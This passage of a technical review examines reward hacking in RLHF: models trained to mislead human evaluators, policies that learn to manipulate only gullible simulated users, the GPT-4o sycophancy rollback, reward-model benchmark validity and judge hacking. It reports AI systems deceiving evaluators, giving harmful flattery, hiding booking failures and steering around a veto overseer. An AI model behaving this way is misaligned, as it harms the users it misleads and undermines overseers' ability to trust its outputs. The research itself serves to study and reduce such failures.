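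Other proposals monitor training while it runs. *EvalStop* (2026) halts training when results on a separate evaluation decline, and finds this a better signal than either the reward model's score or the training loss. It stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs by mistake. However, the runs were simulated, and the failing ones followed the pattern Gao and colleagues had measured, so the test assumed the kind of decline the method is meant to detect.

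*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training. With a standard reward model, this gave better results than a KL penalty, which restricts the policy even where the reward is sound. Such a detector could reduce the need for gold scores during training. But validating it still required a more trusted judge, GPT-4, to compare the finished models' answers.

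Goodhart's law also applies to gold scores, though to a lesser degree. Choosing the best-scoring of 47 snapshots of a policy selects partly for luck, which is the regressional effect again. For this reason, Raychev and colleagues, who usually had 47 snapshots per run, report the average of each run's five best scores as well as the single highest. Scoring the chosen snapshot again with fresh gold evaluations would remove the bias.

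In scalable oversight, the supervisors have no gold score for the real task. They could find the stopping point on a similar task with known answers and use it on the real one, but this assumes that quality peaks at the same point on both. The peak has moved with the size of the proxy, the amount of data and, in some studies, the size of the policy, so the two training setups would need to match in at least those respects.

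## Training against human evaluators

Gao and colleagues measured their curves without human raters, so they could not show whether training also makes a model better at fooling people. Testing this requires human evaluators, questions with known answers, and outputs from before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test, with about 150 hours of human evaluation, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

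### Wrong answers that people approve

One task came from QuALITY, the reading test used in the 2022 sandwiching experiment. Wen and colleagues cut each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The other task came from APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of that problem's tests, an average of 34.

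No person scored outputs during training, because that would have cost too much. The researchers optimized automatic stand-ins for human judgment instead:

- **QuALITY, task-specific reward:** a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and their supporting arguments. The people had judged without a time limit.
- **QuALITY, general reward:** a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two models' replies.
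- **APPS:** a reward for passing the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and this reward copied their habit. It correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the verdicts of different people correlated with each other (0.63).

The policies were small models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. People took part only after training, when they judged outputs from before and after it without knowing which were which. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to look at the story, the question and the model's argument. For APPS, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts. The researchers had already dropped ten candidates from each group for poor or careless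 work.

| Before → after training | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The main results are the rises of 24.1 points on QuALITY and 18.3 points on APPS in the bottom row. Accuracy hardly changed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-examination of the study, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) report that accuracy with the general reward went from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

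The bottom row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it rose because the errors became more convincing, not because their number changed. In the invented example of the judge with 89% accuracy, the judge approved 12% of wrong answers when the errors were plain and over 98% once persuasive errors had replaced them. Wen and colleagues measured the same share for human evaluators and found a smaller rise. Their policies had never received feedback from these evaluators, so whatever worked on the stand-ins also worked on people.

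QuALITY evaluators used the full three minutes in both conditions, and APPS evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The error rate also rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones. It rose for 71% and 76% of them under the two QuALITY rewards and for 90% on APPS. With only ten people, though, the APPS rise was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

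Wen and colleagues also read the outputs to see how they misled evaluators. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more relevant and its arguments were no longer self-contradictory. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which led evaluators to rely on a few tests instead of reading the code. On one problem, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but that model's programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

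Policies trained on true correctness served as a control. Their accuracy rose, and approval of their wrong outputs grew much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on this work with AI feedback in place of human feedback. When they reran the QuALITY training with the general reward, they got the same simulated result: reward rose and accuracy slipped. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

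The code suggested that this happened because of what each model was shown. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it could judge only how plausible the argument sounded. The policy received the story, but the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens (word fragments). Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it rated about 86 to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer. On those questions the policy could only guess the answer, so it could earn more reward only by making its argument more persuasive. The made-up quotations in the earlier example earned reward because the reward model could not check them against the story.

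They then fixed the setup by giving both models the whole story, which required a newer policy, Llama 3.1, that can handle longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, and the reward hacking disappeared.

Another run kept the newer model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories and the blind reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but Chandna and colleagues report no reward hacking here either, because they define it as reward rising while accuracy falls. This definition is narrower than the original claim. It excludes a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance, even though that policy could still be getting approval for wrong answers.

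The original authors replied in the version posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They said that they had built flaws into the rewards deliberately, to imitate supervisors who lack the time to check a long text. They still regard the deception of human evaluators as unintended, because they never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree. They also defended shortening the stories, saying that common training software shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither the deliberate flaws nor the shortening. They add that in earlier studies, judges who could not read the story had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

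Both sides have a point, because the two omissions are different problems. Scalable oversight is about overseers who can't check the facts, although this reward model had even less information than the human evaluators it stood in for, who had the story for three minutes. Shortening the policy's input left it unable to answer, which has nothing to do with weak oversight. If the control run used the same shortened stories, however, the policy could still have learned to answer more correctly, and the reward model's lack of access to the story explains more of the failure.

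Nobody in the exchange disputes that people approved more wrong outputs from these trained models. But this observation no longer supports the claim that a standard training pipeline produces the effect, and Chandna and colleagues think the reported effect sizes are probably much inflated. The programming result is more reliable. About 35% of the problem statements were cut short, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They did not rerun that experiment or the one with the task-specific reward.

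The researchers did not repeat the human study either, so nobody knows how people would judge the repaired model. Its accuracy of 72% is not enough to tell, because accuracy can rise while nearly all the remaining errors become persuasive ones, as in the invented judge example under mild optimization. Nearly all of the 28% of answers that the repaired model still got wrong could also be persuasive.

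Lukas Fluri, one of the re-examiners, has since joined in a broader criticism. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies attributing human-like misbehaviour to models are too weakly supported to guide critical safety decisions.

### Paid annotators and end users

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in a product. The approval in that case came from users, whereas Wen and colleagues imitated something closer to paid *annotators*, people a developer hires to judge outputs. Annotators differ from users in several ways.

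An annotator has instructions and no personal stake in the answer, and may earn more for being right, as the evaluators in this study did. A user who clicks thumbs-up is often rating advice about their own life, and may click because they liked hearing it. They click within minutes, while bad advice may take months to do harm. Developers still have good reasons to want these ratings, because they are free, arrive constantly and track the satisfaction that keeps people using a product.

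The model also has more information about a user than about an annotator. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot in conversation, and some chatbots store information from earlier conversations. Suppose that a flattering lie gains as much approval from a gullible person as it loses from a sceptical one. If the model can't tell which kind of person is judging it, lying increases its total approval only when more than half of its judges are gullible. If it can, it gains approval by lying only to the gullible ones, however few there are. Annotators who chat with the model before rating it may reveal this information too, so they are less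 protected from targeted lies.

Anonymous annotators can still be inaccurate. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on training from human feedback, most of which did not report how often their annotators agreed.

### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

Williams and colleagues tested the danger from user feedback directly, with simulated users. Carroll, who also helped re-examine the QuALITY study, was a lead author. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already had safety training. In each round, it held conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained it on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and used the updated model in the next round.

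The conversations started from about 128,000 opening situations in four settings, which the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, generate.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket or table | Good news, with the booking system's error hidden from the user | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
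| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model almost never showed it in most of these settings. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model showed similar patterns.

Not everyone who confides in a chatbot wants encouragement to do harm, so Williams and colleagues mixed "gameable" users, who reward such encouragement, with others who reward sound advice. The policy could read a short profile of each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to give them harmful advice and everyone else appropriate advice. It did not need the "gullible" label to tell users apart, and learned the distinction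 even faster in a version where half the users were gameable and the profiles differed only in favourite colour.

The policy had more trouble telling users apart without a profile. In the two hardest versions, the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the policy had to rely on the user's next reply. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the rest. Uncertainty about the user therefore made the targeting less precise, but some of the harm reached people who had not rewarded it.

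Such selective behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If a model misbehaves with 2% of its users, a reviewer who reads 30 random conversations has a 55% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests also missed it. On one benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the policy scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training with 2% gameable users (lower is better).

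The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful therapy talk but improved the sycophancy score to 0.06, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the policy found harmful behaviour that this overseer let through. It stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking, for example by suggesting that a film festival with subtitles might be tiring.

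In the study's 2024 preprint, when one policy reasoned before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. Its reasoning quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user for that supposed benefit. Openly harmful motives were rare.

The users were models following prompts, and some of the settings were artificial. The booking system always failed, and risky actions always turned out pleasantly. The experiments therefore don't measure how often real feedback would produce such behaviour. They do show that a small group of exploitable raters can be enough to produce it when the policy can recognize them. Experiments with real users would have been expensive and, in settings like these, ethically doubtful.

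### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months after Williams and colleagues first published their results, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on real user feedback. The rollout finished on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

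OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of these changes, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

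Before the release, the update went through several checks:

- **Offline evaluations**, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those on behaviour.
- **A/B tests**, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with those to the old one, suggested that people liked it.
- **Expert testers** found the model's behaviour slightly "off". Some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly asked them to look for.
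- **Sycophancy evaluations** were not part of the release process, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

The company acted on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test had a particular weakness as a check on this update, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. If training has taught a model to please users at the expense of their interests, that will look like an improvement in a test of whether users are pleased. OpenAI was partly checking the proxy reward against itself. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but the model had not been trained on their ratings.

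OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This last change would deal with cases where users approve of advice until they see its consequences, but not with harm that they never connect to the chatbot's advice.

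### Human-subject evidence from 2026

One later experiment suggests why users might fail to notice such harm. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) asked participants to work out a hidden rule, "even numbers", with feedback from a chatbot. Feedback that confirmed their guesses made them less likely to find the rule and raised their confidence in their guesses by 9.5 points on average. Feedback that contradicted their guesses lowered confidence by 20.6 points. An ordinary GPT model, not instructed to flatter, raised confidence by 5.4 points, which the paper found statistically equivalent to the effect of deliberate confirmation. People who are more confident but less informed may not know to penalize the model for misleading them, though the experiment involved no training and did not test whether confident participants would have given better ratings.

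In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used people's votes for further training. Ten AI agents each turned the same base model into a chat assistant. Visitors to a conference and a website asked questions, compared two anonymous assistants' answers and voted. Each agent then received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it before people voted again.

Eight of the ten assistants improved against a fixed reference model, with a median gain of 28 rating points after adjusting for length and formatting. If gains and losses were equally likely, eight or more assistants would improve by chance about once in 18 tries. Benchmark scores barely changed, and their changes had no clear relation to the changes in human rating (a correlation of −0.19). The assistant that improved most went from an expected 23% of votes against the reference model to 45%, while its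 median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The original answers may well have been too short to be adequate, so the extra length isn't proof of gaming, but the longer answer had won 72% of decisive votes in the first round.

Another assistant gave much more help with harmful requests after the second round of training, as measured by its score on the StrongREJECT test, which rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' instructions had not mentioned safety. Every agent received both the votes and the extra training time, so it is unclear which of them caused any of these changes. It is also unclear whether the assistants had become better at misleading people, because visitors asked their own questions and there was no answer key for checking the winning answers.

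## Reward-model test scores and the policies they produce

Studies with human evaluators are too expensive to repeat with a dozen different overseers, but studies with reward models are cheap enough. Researchers can test many reward models on the same fixed answers, optimize a policy against each, and check whether the models with the best test scores produce the best policies.

### What pairwise accuracy measures

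The usual static test of a reward model is *pairwise accuracy*. Each test item consists of a prompt x, a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻. People, or a check such as an answer key, determine which answer is better. The reward model r scores both, and

accuracy = (number of items with r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)) / (number of items).

Guessing which of two answers is better gives 50% accuracy. Some benchmarks are stricter. Most items in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) require the reward model to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gives only 25%.

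A reward model's benchmark accuracy is an average over the prompts and answers that the benchmark's builders collected, often from models other than the one developers will train. Every error counts equally, so overrating an answer the policy will never give lowers accuracy as much as overrating one it will give constantly after training.

Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that scores three answers 1, 2 and 3 is as accurate as one that scores them 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and best-of-n selection picks the same answer with either. In training with a KL penalty, however, dividing all rewards by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the penalty weight by 100, so the second model would barely change the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model's scores vary little across the starting policy's answers, true quality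 improves slowly, however accurate the model is. This variation depends on which answers the policy gives, so the best reward model can differ from one policy to another.

### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that tested human evaluators, measured in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each one to vary their quality. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. A proxy's accuracy was how often it agreed with the gold model on pairs from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark.

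They optimized a policy against each reward model in two ways: best-of-1,280 selection, and *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. To compute a policy's regret exactly, they would have needed the best possible policy at a given KL divergence, which nobody can find for a language model. They used a substitute, the share of the achievable gain that the policy kept:

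share kept = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀)).

J is the average gold score, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimized against the proxy, and π\* a policy optimized directly against the gold model with the same settings. A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means the policy got worse.

More accurate proxies generally led to better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and the share kept was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean accuracy ranked the policies perfectly. Accuracy was less useful for identifying the best policy. Under PPO, the policy from the most accurate proxy had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, about the same as if it had always ranked second.

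Proxies with similar accuracy could also behave very differently. When the model trained on unflipped labels served as the gold model, gold scores hardly fell even under heavy best-of-n selection, but they fell noticeably for nearly all proxies when the gold model was the one trained with 15% of labels flipped.

Random noise alone can't explain this. Suppose that a proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Accuracy then determines how much of any gain in the proxy reward is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues calculated the relation numerically, but it also has a closed form:

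real share = sin²(180° × (accuracy − ½)).

About 10% of the gain is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about 90% at 90% accuracy. Under this assumption, two proxies with equal accuracy would lose equal shares of their gains, and neither would make the policy worse. Some measured results were clear outliers from this curve, and Wen, Lou and colleagues think the other forms of Goodhart's law may explain them.

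Flipping labels at random is an artificial way to make a bad reward model, since real ones tend to make systematic errors. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the amount of training data instead, and accuracy predicted best-of-n results less well than when they varied the underlying language model.

### Benchmarks compared by overoptimization

Accuracy might predict more with better test items. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways of building a reward-model test. They used 14 publicly available reward models and mathematics problems, where the right answer is not a matter of preference.

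They first measured how much quality each reward model loses under selection. A policy wrote 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the reward model picked the best of n for increasing n. They fitted the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues to the results, and also to those of a trusted measure that did the picking itself. The *degree of overoptimization* is the area between the two curves, relative to the area under the trusted one:

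γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx.

Here f is the curve for the trusted measure, g is the curve for the reward model, and x is the square root of the KL divergence. A γ of zero means that selecting with the reward model works as well as selecting with the trusted measure. In one version the trusted measure was whether the final answer was correct, and in the other it was the strongest available reward model.

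Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 model calls per reward model, so a test that predicts it with far fewer calls would be useful. The table shows how well some of the designs predicted γ with two policies. The figures are r², the share of the variation in γ that the test scores account for, with correctness as the trusted measure.

| Correct solutions in each item | Wrong solutions in each item | r², MetaMATH-Mistral policy | r², Llama 3 policy |
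|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three style variants from GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
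| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The design in the top row comes from the mathematics part of RewardBench, and its scores provide almost no information about γ. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could score well by favouring short answers without checking any mathematics. Kim and colleagues therefore conclude that the good and bad answers should differ as little as possible except in correctness. They also found that a test should compare several answers per problem, and that these should come from many different models, since restyling a single answer adds little variety.

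Their γ predicted the quality of the optimized policies well, with an r² above 0.7 even for PPO. But the tests that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting PPO results. One test design had an r² near 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO performance, while another exceeded 0.83 with PPO. Kim and colleagues measured γ with best-of-n, which depends only on which answer scores highest, whereas PPO learns from the scores of all the answers it samples. They warn that designing a benchmark to match γ as closely as possible would itself be subject to Goodhart's law, and they recommend using γ to check benchmarks, not as a target for designing them. The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each PPO correlation is based on only about ten reward models, so the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be chance.

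### Human votes on the trained policies

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge language models trained with different reward models. They gave nine leading reward models the same 8,000 prompts, each with 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the good example, and another answer became the bad one. They trained one copy of Llama by DPO on each reward model's pairs, then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes on their answers in six days.

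The trained policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine reward models produced policies rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The lowest-rated policy was trained with a 340-billion-parameter reward model. All nine reward models were among the better ones on RewardBench, but their scores there correlated negatively with the policies' ratings.

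A different static test did much better. Frick and colleagues had collected 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena, and a reward model's accuracy on these votes best predicted how people would rate the policy it produced. They report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluation and the ratings. A reward model's ability to rank the 20 chatbots in the earlier data correctly overall hardly mattered, since errors on single answers can average out in such a ranking, while training relies on scores for single answers.

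This is good but limited evidence that a static test can be informative. With nine models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true one from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had compared many metrics. The test and the final ratings also came from visitors to the same website, so the result concerns predicting human approval, which may differ from predicting correctness. The training was also mild, since each reward model labelled the answers only once.

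### Rewards that fail to train a new policy

Developers sometimes judge a learned reward by the behaviour of the policy they trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, show that this can be misleading. In each round of the method they studied, a policy acts, a labeller compares short clips of its behaviour, and the researchers update the reward model and train the policy further. After many rounds, they froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. They call it a *relearning failure* when the new policy does badly although the original did well.

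One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is mostly forward speed. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, labelled according to the true reward with some randomness. When the researchers gave the original policy more training between rounds of labelling, it ran better, but new policies trained on the finished reward model ran worse.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that this result comes from the clips used in the comparisons. With more training, the original policy soon ran well, so most of the clips showed good running, whereas with less training they ranged from bad to good. A new policy starts out moving at random, and a reward model trained mostly on good running has seen little data of that kind. More training did not have the same effect in a simple grid environment.

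Another grid environment had two rooms, and the agent earned its true reward by staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely left that room, so the reward model learned little about the outer one and sometimes gave it high scores by accident. Some new policies found these scores and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models, each trained on a different resampling of the data, removed these failures but barely affected the original policy. An evaluation of the original policy alone would not have shown the improvement.

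These environments are far simpler than language, and the failures are not inevitable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the test with reward functions it had corrected using human preferences, and the corrected functions generally worked for new policies. In a simulated pandemic, longer training improved the results. In a glucose-monitoring task, however, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

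With language models, too, how well a reward model works depends on the policy being trained. Malik and colleagues found that PPO results can get significantly worse when the reward model and the policy come from different base models. The top reward model on a benchmark may therefore be a poor choice for a particular policy.

### Replications from 2026

In the most direct recent replication, reward-model accuracy predicted policy improvement less well than in the earlier studies. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, chosen for their wide range of benchmark scores, and used a separate reward model to provide the gold score. The correlation between accuracy and improvement in the gold score stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. This may be partly because the 13 models came from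 different developers, whereas the ten in the synthetic study differed only in label noise.

Shang and colleagues also analyse which errors matter. In their simplified setting, training pushes up an answer's score inside the policy at a rate of

p × (r − average reward),

where p is the answer's current probability and r its reward. An answer that earns less than the average becomes less likely, so a misjudgement among such answers usually does no harm. Some errors even help. Suppose that the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and all others earn −1. The average is about −0.82, so training initially pushes the mediocre answer up about 90 times as fast as the best one. The policy can then get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave it −1 would steer the policy straight to the best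 answer.

"Harm-aware" accuracy does not penalize a wrong ranking if all the bad answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement was still below 0.4.

They also prove that errors on sufficiently rare answers have almost no effect on training for a limited time. The maximum frequency at which this holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The result is therefore consistent with the earlier example, in which persuasive errors grew from 1% of answers to 60%.

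Raychev and colleagues found that a reward model with higher static accuracy can train a worse policy. At every size they tested, reward models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were more accurate than those that answered directly. Yet the direct models trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons, and across all eight, their policies' peak ratings averaged 126 points higher. One reasoning reward model's accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3% over the last 50 steps of its training, but the earlier version trained a better policy.

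The gold judge, however, may have favoured the policies trained against direct judges, because it also answered directly and came from the same model family. When another judge compared the best stories from both kinds of training on 80 prompts, it chose those from direct-judge training 42 times, close to an even split. In one of the comparisons that the direct judges won, 94% of the winning policy's stories began with the same line. The reversal is therefore well established in this gold judge's scores, but not in the quality of the writing.

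### What makes a static test predictive

The strength of optimization affects how far a static score can be trusted. In a separate set of PPO runs, Wen, Lou and colleagues found that a moderate KL penalty raised the rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy results from 0.48 to 0.67. But the penalty did not make the best policy easier to pick, as the average reciprocal rank of the policy trained on the most accurate proxy fell from 0.52 to 0.40.

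The test answers should also resemble the ones the policy will have to choose between. Wen, Lou and colleagues got the most predictive scores for best-of-n by pairing a middling answer with a poor one, and for PPO, which optimized harder, by pairing a top-ranked answer with a middling one. Taking all the test answers from the starting policy did not consistently help, perhaps because training soon moves the policy away from those answers.

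A correct verdict is more informative when the reward model reaches it for the right reason. Kim and colleagues ensured this by removing clues such as length. *R-Align* (2026) checks the reasons that a reward model writes down. On one benchmark, accuracy alone correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also counted the soundness of the reasons correlated at 0.95. Accuracy may be a better predictor in general than this result suggests, because the models tested differed little in accuracy, all scoring between 73% and 76%.

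A reward model can be accurate on average and still make errors that training will exploit. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted human ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward models that judge robots from images, uses the exponential formula for the optimal policy to predict which outcomes training will make more common. One of these reward models performed well on average but poorly on those outcomes.

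The same check would have revealed the weakness of the judge that scored 89% on a static test. The judge approved 99% of persuasive wrong answers, so its accuracy on a test of only such answers would have been 1%. But developers would need examples of these answers to build that test before training had made them common.

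## Predicting which AI judges will be hacked in training

Developers can use a language model as an overseer without training it on people's preferences. They give it instructions, show it an answer and use its verdict as the reward. A policy trained on this reward may win approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing better work, which researchers call *judge hacking*. Four studies from late 2026 are relevant to how well developers can predict judge hacking before training starts.

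The most direct warning sign is the *false-acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives an exact formula for how it separates approval from truth:

approval − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false-acceptance rate − accuracy × false-rejection rate.

Zhou (a different Zhou from the website study's) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school math problems from the GSM8K dataset without reasoning first. The model then judged its own answers and trained on those verdicts. At the start, 21% of its answers were correct, but it approved 72% of them, including 65% of the wrong ones. Training raised approval to an average of 94% over three runs, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

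The gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, so it stays small when the policy makes few errors. When the model reasoned before answering, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. Zhou therefore ranks setups by a *risk score*, (1 − accuracy) × false-acceptance rate. This score is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted.

The four later studies all train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each question, the policy generates a group of answers, usually eight. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A reward therefore matters only relative to the rewards of the other answers to the same question.

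### The judge's capability and its lead over the policy

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, and that its single-player baseline hacked a weakened judge faster. Weakening the judge while keeping the same policy lowers both the judge's absolute capability and its capability relative to the policy, so either could explain the faster hacking.

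In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) varied both the policy and the judge. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems against eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The judges stayed frozen during training. They saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and replied yes or no without reasoning. Wang ran each of 12 combinations of policy and judge two to four times, for a total of 42 runs.

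Wang measured a judge's skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, using answers from the policy before training. The gap between judge and policy is

gap = logit(AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

The outcome is the *fooled fraction*, (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀), where F₀ is the false-acceptance rate before training and F is the current rate. It is 0 if the rate has not changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. Wang recorded when the fooled fraction reached 0.5, and also its average over steps 101 to 150, called the plateau.

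If the skill gap between judge and policy determines how quickly the judge is hacked, a judge with a larger lead over its policy should last at least as long as one with a smaller lead. If the judge's own skill determines it, the more skilled judge should last longer. After a first stage of runs, Wang specified two pairs of judge-policy combinations with broadly similar gaps for which these predictions conflict.

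| Pair | Policy | Judge | Judge AUC | Gap | Step when fooled fraction reaches 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
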